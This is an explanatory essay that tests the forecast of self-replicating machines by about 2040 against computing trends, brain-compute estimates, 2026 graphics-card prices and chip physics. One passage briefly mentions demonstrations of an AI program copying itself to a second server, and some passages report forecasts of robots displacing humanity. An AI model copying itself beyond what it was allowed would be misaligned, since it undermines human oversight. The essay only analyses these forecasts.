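# Will growing computing power produce fully self-replicating machines by about 2040?

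## The claim, who made it and the terms it uses

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a group of machines, that makes working copies of itself, which can in turn make more. Some popular writers on technology forecast that such machines will exist by about 2040 and will need no people to run them. They base this on the amount of calculation that a fixed sum of money buys, which has doubled many times since the middle of the twentieth century. If the doubling continues, they argue, computers will match the human brain, and machines with that much intelligence will take over the building of machines. They expect technology to then change too quickly for anyone to predict or direct, a stage they call the singularity.

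People repeat the forecast in several forms; some leave out the robots and others leave out the date. No prominent author seems to have written that machines will be "fully self-replicating by 2040". The phrase appears to combine separate predictions that need different evidence.

### Moravec's date

The closest thing to an original source for the claim is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile by the science fiction writer Charles Platt, reported Moravec's belief that robots could be as intelligent as people by 2040, and that they would eventually evolve on their own and displace humanity. The wording was Platt's, and Elon University's database of old predictions records it as a paraphrase. Moravec gave the date himself in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for Scientific American, where he expected "a freely moving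 machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being" by 2040. The line under the article's title, however, gave 2050 as the year when computer brains would start to rival human ones.

The 2040 date predates 1995. *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, by Dike Blair, traces it to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which he plotted the history of computing power, estimated the power of the brain and extended the curve until the two met. Moravec told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to reach human equivalence by the mid-1980s, and that a slightly more careful calculation around 1978 had added another twenty years. He later collected a hundred data points on past computers and did the exercise rigorously. He called his projection at least 50 percent probable.

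Self-copying machines are only a small part of this history. Moravec imagined companies moving some of their operations into space, where a small "seed colony" of robots would use local ore and sunlight to build everything they needed, including copies of themselves. Neither he nor Platt gave a date for this, and the Scientific American article does not discuss robots that build robots.

One remark in the profile does connect the copying with the date, but only by inference. Moravec told Platt that by around 2040 people would do no job better than robots. Those jobs include making robots, mining copper, running a chip factory and repairing a power station, so a reader could fairly conclude that robots would by then be able to make robots without human help. Besides that ability, full self-replication requires machines in place at every mine, factory and power station in the supply chain,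 and Moravec gave no year for that.

### Related forecasts, with and without a computing curve

Several better-known predictions resemble Moravec's. Some of them rest on the measured improvement of computers, and a slowdown in chip progress would weaken only those.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady progress of computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec, so his forecast and Moravec's are not independent.

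Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, chose 2045 as the date of the singularity. He regarded the performance that a dollar buys as the driver of progress in every other field, according to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay that looks back at his 2005 book. He expected far more from the mid-2040s than a machine as clever as a person. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes the book as arguing that the computing capacity people produce each year would by then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Kurzweil considered the early 2030s but rejected them because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. His 2045 and Moravec's 2040 are dates for two very different events.

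Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Wired published in April 2000. They worried him largely because all of them might multiply without human help. He argued that recent advances in molecular electronics, which builds circuits out of single molecules, should let computers keep improving at their usual rate for another thirty years. He thought that computers might therefore support an intelligent robot by about 2030, and that a robot that copies itself would be a small step beyond that, an assumption on which the popular forecast also depends.

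Kurzweil disagreed with Joy's remedy of giving up certain lines of research, but he defended Joy's view that self-replicating machines were feasible. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he recalled a Nobel laureate who had ruled out self-replicating nanoscale machines for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at the current pace, but he believed that the pace doubles every decade, so he expected it to take only 25 calendar years.

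The 25-year figure depends on how the increase in pace is modelled. It assumes that the first decade already runs at twice today's pace, the second at four times and the third at eight times. The first ten years then yield 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace, the next ten yield 40, and five more yield the remaining 40. If the pace instead rises smoothly from today's level, the same progress takes about 30 years. The assumption that the pace doubles every decade is a larger weakness. Engineers can measure the price of a calculation, but nobody has an agreed measure of the general pace of technical progress, so its doubling is much harder to check.

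The British mathematician I. J. Good did not base his argument on the growth of computing power. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument covers the design of improved machines, but not who or what would manufacture them or how long that would take.

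Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the most recent prominent statement, which is also the one most directly about robots that build robots. He spoke by video on 1 September 2026 to a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina (ABC11, *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers*, 2026). SDP Noticias' *mil millones de robots en 10 años superarán a la humanidad* quotes him in Spanish as saying that robots will start to make robots, that growth will be very slow at first and then explosive, and that in about ten years there will be well over a billion humanoid robots, each probably five times as productive as a person. Later that month, Jin (2026) reported a longer version of the forecast in *Миллиард роботов в течение 10 лет, 100 миллиардов — через 20 лет*, with 100 billion robots in twenty years.

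OKdiario's *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)* reconstructs Musk's reasoning as follows: AI improves software, software controls robots, and enough robots will build more robots. In this account, better chips help, but the growth comes from the robots' own output, not from a trend in the price of computing. Musk's date, ten years from the speech, is 2036, which also differs from the popular one.

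SDP Noticias cites a count of 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 in the same months of 2025. Musk's figure of a billion is about 52,000 times 19,100, or nearly sixteen doublings. With 19,100 as a rough starting stock, the number of robots would have to double every seven to eight months for ten years. Shipments have lately grown a little faster than that, but they started from a tiny base and relied on factories that people run, and the pace would have to last for a decade.

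Musk's record on dates is a reason for caution. OKdiario reports that Tesla announced its Optimus robot in August 2021, that Musk promised in April 2025 that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories that year, and that in July 2026 the company was still installing its first production lines. The bank Morgan Stanley also expects more than a billion humanoid robots, but by 2050.

### The basic terms

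Compute is the amount of calculation a machine can do or a task uses, counted in operations. Adding up a receipt with twenty prices takes nineteen additions, whether a cashier does them in a minute or a phone does them in a tiny fraction of a second.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a decimal point. Calculating the cost of 1.5 kilograms of apples at 2.40 a kilogram takes one multiplication, or one FLOP. The number of FLOP in a calculation doesn't depend on how long it takes, so speed is measured in FLOP per second. Moravec used an older unit of speed, millions of instructions per second, and estimated the human brain's computing power at 100 trillion instructions per second. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters for estimates as rough as his.

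Price-performance is how much calculation per second a fixed sum of money buys. If a $600 phone today runs twice as fast as a $600 phone did a few years ago, price-performance has doubled. The world's total compute is a different measure, because it also rises when people buy more phones. An AI company can double its compute in a year by doubling its budget, even if chips don't improve.

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, stays constant. Savings at 7 percent annual interest double roughly every ten years, so 1,000 dollars becomes about 2,000 after ten years, 4,000 after twenty and 8,000 after thirty. The balance gets large but is finite on every date, and there is no particular year when it "takes off".

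A singularity is a supposed point after which technological change is too fast to predict or direct. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of history approaching an "essential singularity", in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam wrote down. Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and tied his own use of the word to superhuman intelligence. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula reaches infinity. This happens in hyperbolic growth, where the doubling time keeps shrinking, but never in exponential growth. Vinge loosely described the event as an "exponential runaway", and many people now take any exponential curve as a sign that a singularity is near.

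### Copying a program and building a machine

The word "self-replicating" also covers two processes with little in common. A program replicates when it copies its files to another computer and starts them there. An AI model whose files fill one terabyte (a trillion bytes) takes a little over 13 minutes to transfer over a connection that carries ten billion bits per second. The transfer adds a copy of the model but no new computer, so the copying stops when the available computers run out.

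A machine replicates when it, or the group of machines it belongs to, manufactures another. Every new robot needs its own motors, bearings, battery, wiring and chips. People or machines have to mine, refine, shape and deliver the material for these parts, and sending files quickly over a network doesn't speed up that work.

Platt's profile describes both file copying and manufacture. Moravec expected robots to pass skills to one another as easily as people send programs over the internet, which is file copying. The seed colony in space is an example of manufacture, and so is the popular forecast for 2040. A demonstration of an AI program copying itself to a second server may matter a good deal for computer security, but it is very weak evidence for that forecast.

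In an intermediate case, a robot arm bolts together other robot arms from parts that people supply. It has made a copy in some sense, and if Musk's robots did only this, he could still claim that robots were building robots. Such an assembly line differs from full self-replication in its closure, meaning how much of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions a system supplies for itself.

### Six premises

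The popular forecast comes apart into six premises:

1. Computer hardware keeps improving at something like its past rate.
2. Society keeps paying for that improvement and for the machines that use it.
3. A brain-sized amount of compute is the right threshold for human-level AI.
4. Capability follows compute, so that machines with enough of it soon gain the matching abilities.
5. AI with those abilities can run all physical production, from mining and energy to chips and final assembly.
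6. The whole chain closes by about 2040.

The premises can fail separately. Moravec supported premise 1 with the observation that computer power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, faster than in earlier decades. In his account of the robot business, premise 2 failed while premise 1 held. From the late 1980s on, small companies developed industrial mobile robots that steered by markers such as bar codes and by fixed features such as walls and doorways. Many industrial customers were eager, but most lost interest when they learned that installation and every change of route required an expensive specialist. In 1999 only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide.

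Experts at the time disagreed widely about premise 3. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Some participants believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons compute so much that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, a gap of a thousand closes after about 10 doublings, or 15 years, around 2007. A gap of ten billion closes after about 33 doublings, or 50 years, around 2042.

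Moravec acknowledged that premise 4 was an assumption. He said it would be refuted if robots still lacked particular animal or human skills after their computers had matched the whole brain. Vinge was less optimistic about the timing, because he expected many false starts in developing the software. He thought self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

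Premise 5 received much less argument than the others. Moravec thought that only the artificial brain was missing, because industry already had articulated arms good enough for manual work. That may be right for many single tasks, but it does not show that a population of such machines could maintain its whole supply of materials, parts and energy. Trends in computing power are not direct evidence on that question.

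Premise 6 is about timing, so it can be false even if the other five eventually come true. Moravec's intermediate dates offer an early test of it. He told Platt that around 2010 a first generation of universal robots would be able to repair cars, clean bathrooms and do assembly work in factories. According to OKdiario, very few robots with arms and legs were at work anywhere in 2026, and nearly all of those were in trials.

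## How a doubling time is turned into the year 2040

The date in a forecast like Moravec's comes from a short calculation. The forecaster needs the computing power that a given sum buys today, the computing power that a human-level machine would need (the threshold), and the doubling time. The formula is:

years to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The log₂ term is the number of doublings needed to get from the present level to the threshold. An eightfold gap, for example, takes three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

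Setting the threshold ten times too low makes the predicted date too early by the same number of years, however far away the date is. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on distant dates, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion.

### Moravec's calculation

Moravec started from the human retina because he had written robot vision programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each region. He knew from experience that one such detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions. A million regions times ten detections per second times 100 instructions is a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

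He then scaled up by weight. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuits about 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000. This gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to 100 million.

Moravec wrote that a typical PC of 1999 would have to be at least a million times more powerful to perform like a brain. That figure was loose, since he also put high-end desktop machines at 1,000 MIPS, which would have to be only 100,000 times more powerful. A millionfold gap takes about 20 doublings to close, and a 100,000-fold gap takes about 17.

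| Doubling time | Years to close a millionfold gap | Date, counted from 1999 | Date for a 100,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 2019 | 2016 |
| 18 months | 30 | 2029 | 2024 |
| 24 months | 40 | 2039 | 2032 |

At the yearly doubling that Moravec reported for the 1990s, the gap would close in 2019. Yet he wrote that closing it would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", and he did not explain the difference. Closing it in 30 years requires doubling every 18 months, the rate he reported for the 1980s, while 40 years requires doubling every two years, the rate he reported for the decades before. The familiar date of 2040 therefore fits the slowest of his three rates.

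In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) tested his brain estimate against chess, using IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took the close match as support for his figure. This support is weak, because nobody had measured that share, and a third would also have sounded plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed to win.

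### Thirty years of revisions

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates had changed since the 1970s.

| Time of estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Basis | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Switching operations in the brain | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
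| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | The same | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

He raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold, which adds between six and seven doublings. He also cut the budget from billions of dollars to $1,000, a factor of more than a million, which adds over twenty doublings. Most of the delay came from his choice of a cheaper machine. Between the last two rows, the threshold rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, but the date hardly moved, because the price of computing, according to new data, was falling faster than he had assumed.

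Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. That budget suits a forecast of when robots will exist in large numbers. For the first human-level machine, a much larger budget is reasonable and gives an earlier date.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) asked whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the largest one available. Moravec replied with a small model in which a researcher's computer costs $100,000 a year and starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The computer reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If ten researchers get $10 million machines instead, they reach that power in year 14, so spending a hundred times as much per researcher saves six years. Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error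 by then.

### Kurzweil's thresholds

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (a 2 followed by 16 zeros), 200 times Moravec's figure. In his 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, although elsewhere in it he wrote "around 2020". He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of all human brains, which he counted as ten billion, around 2049. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave 2020 and 2055 for the same two milestones.

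Getting from one brain to ten billion takes 33 doublings. Price-performance has to double about every nine months to fit them between 2023 and 2049. With a constant doubling time of one year, it would reach ten billion brains in 2056, and with two years, in 2089. Kurzweil believed that the doubling time was shrinking, as it had during the twentieth century, and his later dates depend on this.

His singularity date of 2045 requires an even faster pace. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world by then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times as much money, so it adds 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, about as much as all human brains perform. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶, so a trillion dollars buys a billion times that, which is how he reached his figure of a billion times all human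 intelligence. Price-performance would have to double another 30 times in less than fifteen years, or at least once every six months.

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gave no clear reason for placing the singularity at a billion times human intelligence. If machines equal to all of humanity arrive every year in the early 2030s, the great disruption could come then.

### How far the threshold moves the date

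A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so if the threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date comes 3.3 years later with a 12-month doubling time, 5 years later with 18 months and 6.6 years later with 24 months. Kurzweil argued that errors of several orders of magnitude shift his prediction by relatively few years. This holds only if doublings are fast, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude.

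The most thorough review is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. On this basis he found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

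The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans about 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if each took one year and 27 if each took two. This spread alone could move a forecast of 2040 to the late 2020s or the 2050s. Moravec's 10¹⁴ lies inside the range, but Carlsmith trusted his method less, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's paper alongside Hanson, made the same objection in 1998. He counted signals between groups of neurons instead and got 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

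Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough, given the right software. A cleverly written program might need much less, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

### What a graphics card buys in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast is now old enough to check. His threshold was 100 trillion instructions per second. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, performs up to 104.8 trillion FLOP per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. The figures are close but not directly comparable, because an instruction is not the same as a FLOP.

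The choice of unit changes the result by a factor of two. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 cores that run at up to 2.41 billion cycles per second, or about 52 trillion core cycles per second. The figure of 104.8 trillion counts two FLOP per cycle, because a core can multiply and add in a single instruction. At one instruction per core per cycle, the card reaches about half of Moravec's threshold. His MIPS figures also came from benchmark programs, whereas 104.8 trillion is a maximum that the card approaches only when every core is busy.

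Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second for the same card. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists this as the speed for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, with an extra doubling for calculations that skip zeros. The advertised number is 32 times the 32-bit figure, or five doublings. Comparing it with an older computer's speed at full precision therefore adds five doublings of apparent progress that come only from the change of measure.

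The card's price has also changed a lot. Nvidia announced it at $1,999 in January 2025, and it sold for about $2,250 that September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. By mid-November 2026 the cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Manufacturers were diverting scarce components to AI data centres. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards in general had become 35 percent more expensive in three months.

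At the announced price, $1,000 bought 52 trillion FLOP per second. In November 2026 it bought 16 trillion, so price-performance for this card had fallen by more than two thirds. The fall may be temporary, since German prices were declining from their peak by the end of that month. Even then, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) put the cheapest card at 7,176 euros.

Over a longer period, computing power per dollar has still risen steeply. In 1999 Apple's iBook laptop offered a little over 500 MIPS for $1,600, or about 310 MIPS per $1,000. Ignoring the difference in units, the improvement from the iBook to the RTX 5090 implies a doubling time of about 18 months at the card's announced price and 21 months at its November 2026 price. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the card needs a computer around it and is fast only at work that it can split into many parallel parts.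 Even so, the pace is slower than the yearly doubling of the 1990s.

A single consumer product now roughly reaches Moravec's speed threshold, but not yet for $1,000. The card's announced price was twice that, and American consumer prices have risen by about the same factor since 1998. Its price in November 2026 was six times the $1,000 target.

Memory is much further behind. In his 1998 paper, Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100,000 gigabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times too little. Its memory would have to double nearly 12 more times to meet his requirement.

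Kurzweil's forecast did worse. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2023. Two years later, at the announced price, it bought about a 400th as many. The 4-bit figure is a fairer test, because he assumed that the simple calculations in a neural network would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. By that figure, $1,000 still bought only about a twelfth of what he predicted.

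The next table starts from the November 2026 price and the 32-bit speed, and shows when $1,000 would buy the computing power in each brain estimate. The dates are counted from the beginning of 2027.

| Threshold (operations per second) | Cost in RTX 5090 cards | Date at 12-month doubling | Date at 24-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, low end of Carlsmith's range | Less than $1,000 | Already passed | Already passed |
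| 10¹⁴, Moravec | $6,600 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | $66,000 | 2033 | 2039 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶, Kurzweil | $1.3 million | 2037 | 2048 |
| 10¹⁷, high end of Carlsmith's range | $6.3 million | 2040 | 2052 |
| 10²¹, Carlsmith's unlikely case | $63 billion | 2053 | 2079 |

Several combinations give dates near 2040, so forecasters with very different beliefs about the brain can arrive at the same year. If 4-bit arithmetic turned out to be good enough, every future date would move up to five doubling times earlier.

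### Why robots came later than their computers

All the dates so far are for hardware. Moravec also predicted what robots would do with that hardware, and those predictions have been much less accurate. His 1999 article described four generations of universal robots. He expected the first around 2010, with 5,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard, enough for simple chores such as dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. Later generations would learn like a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, rehearse actions in simulation like a monkey at 5 million and reason like a person at 100 million.

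The computers for the lizard stage came early. Going from 1,000 MIPS in 1999 to 5,000 takes only 2.3 doublings, so even at two years per doubling they would have arrived around 2004. Small robot vacuum cleaners, which Moravec also predicted, had sold in the millions by 2010, but nobody was selling a person-sized robot that owners could program for almost any simple chore. In 2026 most robots with arms and legs are still in trials, although a gaming card does about as much arithmetic as Moravec assigned to the fourth generation.

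Part of the delay may still be due to hardware. The RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, a heavy load for a battery. Power draw can't be the whole explanation, because a robot can use a remote computer by radio, as Moravec planned for his test robot in 1999.

Moravec expected software to follow once powerful computers were cheap, and called computer power "the pacing factor for AI". His main evidence was that AI programs kept running on machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold. AI budgets had shrunk, and research groups had bought cheaper computers. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, were soon driving across the United States. He expected companies to use sales of simple robots to pay for the engineering of better ones. Evolution had produced intelligence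 by trial and error, and he saw no reason why engineers could not do the same much faster.

Hanson objected that Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those at the same rate. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers each suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second. He called that scenario extreme, but one RTX 5090 provides roughly that much computing power.

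Efforts to simulate the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* illustrate such a bottleneck. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had yet built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The obstacle is that researchers don't know enough about what the neurons do, since simulating only 302 of them hardly requires faster computers.

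Modern AI developers avoid some of this difficulty by training programs on examples, but training a program takes far more compute than running it. Carlsmith describes an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. A computer that could run a human-level program may therefore be much too small to train one. Moravec partly foresaw this, expecting factories to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer and then copy the results into every robot.

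Forecasting capability therefore requires adding time for software development to the hardware date. In his 2008 article, Kurzweil allowed nine years, from brain-scale hardware in 2020 to software in 2029. Moravec's dates imply about ten, from cheap hardware around 2030 to human-level robots by 2040. The first generation of robots he predicted has already taken longer than that. Computers powerful enough for them were available by about 2004, but more than twenty years later, general-purpose household robots are still not ordinary products.

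## Physical limits on faster and more efficient chips

Every date calculated so far assumes that computers keep improving at a constant rate. That assumption usually rests on Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip does arithmetic by turning billions of them on and off. In 1965 Gordon Moore, the head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years from 1980 onwards. The number of transistors on a chip, its speed, its energy use and the price of a calculation now improve at different rates.

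### Moore's law and its neighbours

For about thirty years all of these improved together, thanks to a relationship that Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974. Engineers who made a transistor smaller could lower its voltage in the same proportion. Suppose they shrink its length and width to 0.7 of their old values, so that twice as many transistors fit on the same area. The energy of one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 as well, so the energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², about a third. The smaller transistor also switches about 1.4 times as often, so it draws half as much power as before. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore gives off no more heat than the old one.

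In 1975 David House of Intel predicted that chip performance would double about every 18 months, because chips would have more transistors and the transistors would be faster. Many people still quote his figure as Moore's law.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor built for a very low voltage does not switch off completely, so current leaks through it while it is idle. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives an example based on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors. If its transistors leaked as much as researchers have reported for older designs, such a chip would waste 520 watts while idle. A newer shape of transistor, the FinFET, reduces the loss to about a hundredth of a watt, but voltages remain near 0.7 volts.

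Chipmakers can no longer raise clock speeds in every generation without overheating the chip, so they have added cores that work in parallel. The RTX 5090 graphics card runs at up to 2.4 billion cycles per second, a rate desktop processors reached by 2002.

Gains in energy efficiency slowed too. The engineer Jonathan Koomey found that the number of calculations per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in a second) had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. In 2016 he and Sam Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. This cut the gain over a decade from about 80-fold to about 14-fold.

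The best measurements for AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware*, with data up to 2023, gives doubling times of 2.3 years for arithmetic speed, 2.1 years for price-performance and 3.0 years for energy efficiency. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubled faster among the leading chips, every two years, and its *AI energy use* still gave roughly 40 percent a year in 2026.

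Forecasts of chip price-performance depend heavily on which period of past growth they extend. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, divides the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, price-performance grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Until mid-2024 it grew by only 6 percent a year, a doubling time of 12 years, and then it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

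Arguments about chip progress often cite a still faster figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. If performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

The chip industry expects slower progress in the transistors themselves. In the 2022 edition of its international roadmap, which Ho and colleagues use, the projected spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres (billionths of a metre) to 38 by 2037. If transistors shrink equally in both directions, about 1.6 times as many will fit in the same area, which is less than one doubling in about fifteen years. Hennessy (2026) also notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between generations of manufacturing technology is increasing.

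TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, announced in April 2025 that its A14 process would enter production in 2028. At the same speed, A14 chips should use up to 30 percent less power than chips made with the N2 process of 2025. That implies efficiency would take almost six years to double. Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap nevertheless listed a new product nearly every year until 2028. For the efficiency of AI chips to keep doubling every two years, designers would have to find most of the improvement in circuits, number formats and memory.

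### Heat, wires and memory

Heat is the nearest limit. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, most of it in an 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon, which therefore gives off up to 86 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 6 for a 1,500-watt hotplate 18 centimetres across. Liquid cooling removes more heat than air does, at extra cost, but a chip still can't run all of its transistors at full speed all the time. Heat therefore limits how much computing fits into a given volume. A data centre can spread the work over more chips, but a robot with a small body and a battery has less room to do so.

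Wires are harder to improve than transistors. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire on a chip stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, according to roadmap data that Ho and colleagues collected, so charging it to a given voltage still takes as much energy. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays the signal. Better insulation between wires could cut the capacitance by a factor of four at most, but many better insulators are too brittle for chip manufacturing.

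Fetching data from memory takes far more energy than calculating with it. According to Ho and colleagues, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation. To limit this energy use, programs have to use each number many times after fetching it, but some tasks, such as generating text for a single user, offer few chances to do so.

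Chips' arithmetic speed has been growing faster than their memory capacity and bandwidth (the data memory can deliver per second). According to the Longterm Wiki's copy of Epoch's hardware summary, the memory capacity of AI hardware doubles about every 4 years and its bandwidth about every 4.1. Arithmetic speed doubles every 2.3 years, so over ten years it rises about 20-fold, while bandwidth rises only about 5-fold. Hennessy points out that running many tasks in parallel can hide the delay in reaching memory but cannot overcome a shortage of bandwidth. A forecast based on advertised FLOP per second can therefore overstate a future chip's performance in practice.

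### How much better present transistors can get

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a chip could become if engineers kept today's basic technology, CMOS, which nearly all processors use. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

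The analysis leaves out leakage because leakage should remain negligible as long as voltages are not too low. It uses a wide range for every other quantity.

| Quantity | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance of one centimetre of wire | 0.2 picofarads | 2 picofarads |
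| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

A bare circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers switches the fewest transistors. It needs about 300, of which a tenth typically switch at any one time. Real chips have many more transistors for control and flexibility. The H100 has about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, although a simple 16-bit multiplier might need only 4,800. Many of the extra transistors serve other number formats and tasks.

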